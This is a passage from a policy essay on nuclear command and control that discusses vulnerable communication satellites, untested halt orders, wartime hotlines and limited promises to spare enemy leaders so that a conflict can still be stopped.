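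Leaders can control force only if their orders get through, and Hays shows that this is becoming harder. The American satellites meant to carry nuclear orders mostly carry ordinary military messages, so an enemy who attacked them to win a conventional battle would also cut a route for orders to halt a nuclear one. Hays quotes a former head of Strategic Command who called the separate satellites that warn of missile launches "big, fat, juicy targets". Using dedicated satellites for nuclear orders would make an enemy's intentions clearer, since nobody could attack them by accident, but they might be easier to single out. They would also cost more, and a contract for the first two replacement communications satellites is worth $2.8 billion.

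Hays also points out that several organisations still share responsibility for the system, although the head of Strategic Command is nominally in charge. If no office has to test halt orders as often as launch orders, faults in the halt orders may go unnoticed until a war. Regular drills would expose these faults but would take units out of service for a few hours.

### The enemy's part

Two of the remedies need the enemy's cooperation. One is a protected line between the governments, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. In the invented case, the successor could use it to explain that the base had lost contact and to ask the enemy to keep its aircraft more than 100 kilometres away. That would protect the truce without anyone reaching the crew, but it would also tell the enemy which base was isolated, giving them a target if the truce offer was a trick.

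A hotline is useful only if the person who answers can commit the forces. In Iran in March, that would have meant a line to the joint command as well as to the president. Some leaders would refuse to use a hotline for fear that the signal would reveal their hiding place. Relaying messages through a third country reduces that danger but adds delay.

The other remedy is restraint in attacking leaders. An attacker who leaves them alive may face a better-directed enemy for longer, and some of his own soldiers may die as a result. He also gives the enemy a reason to move generals and radio equipment into any building he has promised to spare. A narrower promise would reduce these risks. It could protect one civilian successor and one transmitter, provided nobody used either to direct attacks, and leave the attacker free to strike the military headquarters.

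No one could enforce such a promise during a war. But the side that received it would know at once if the other broke it, whereas neither government can see whether a person or a program controls the other's missiles. An attacker also has a selfish reason to keep the promise, because the attacker may soon need someone who can order the other side to stop.
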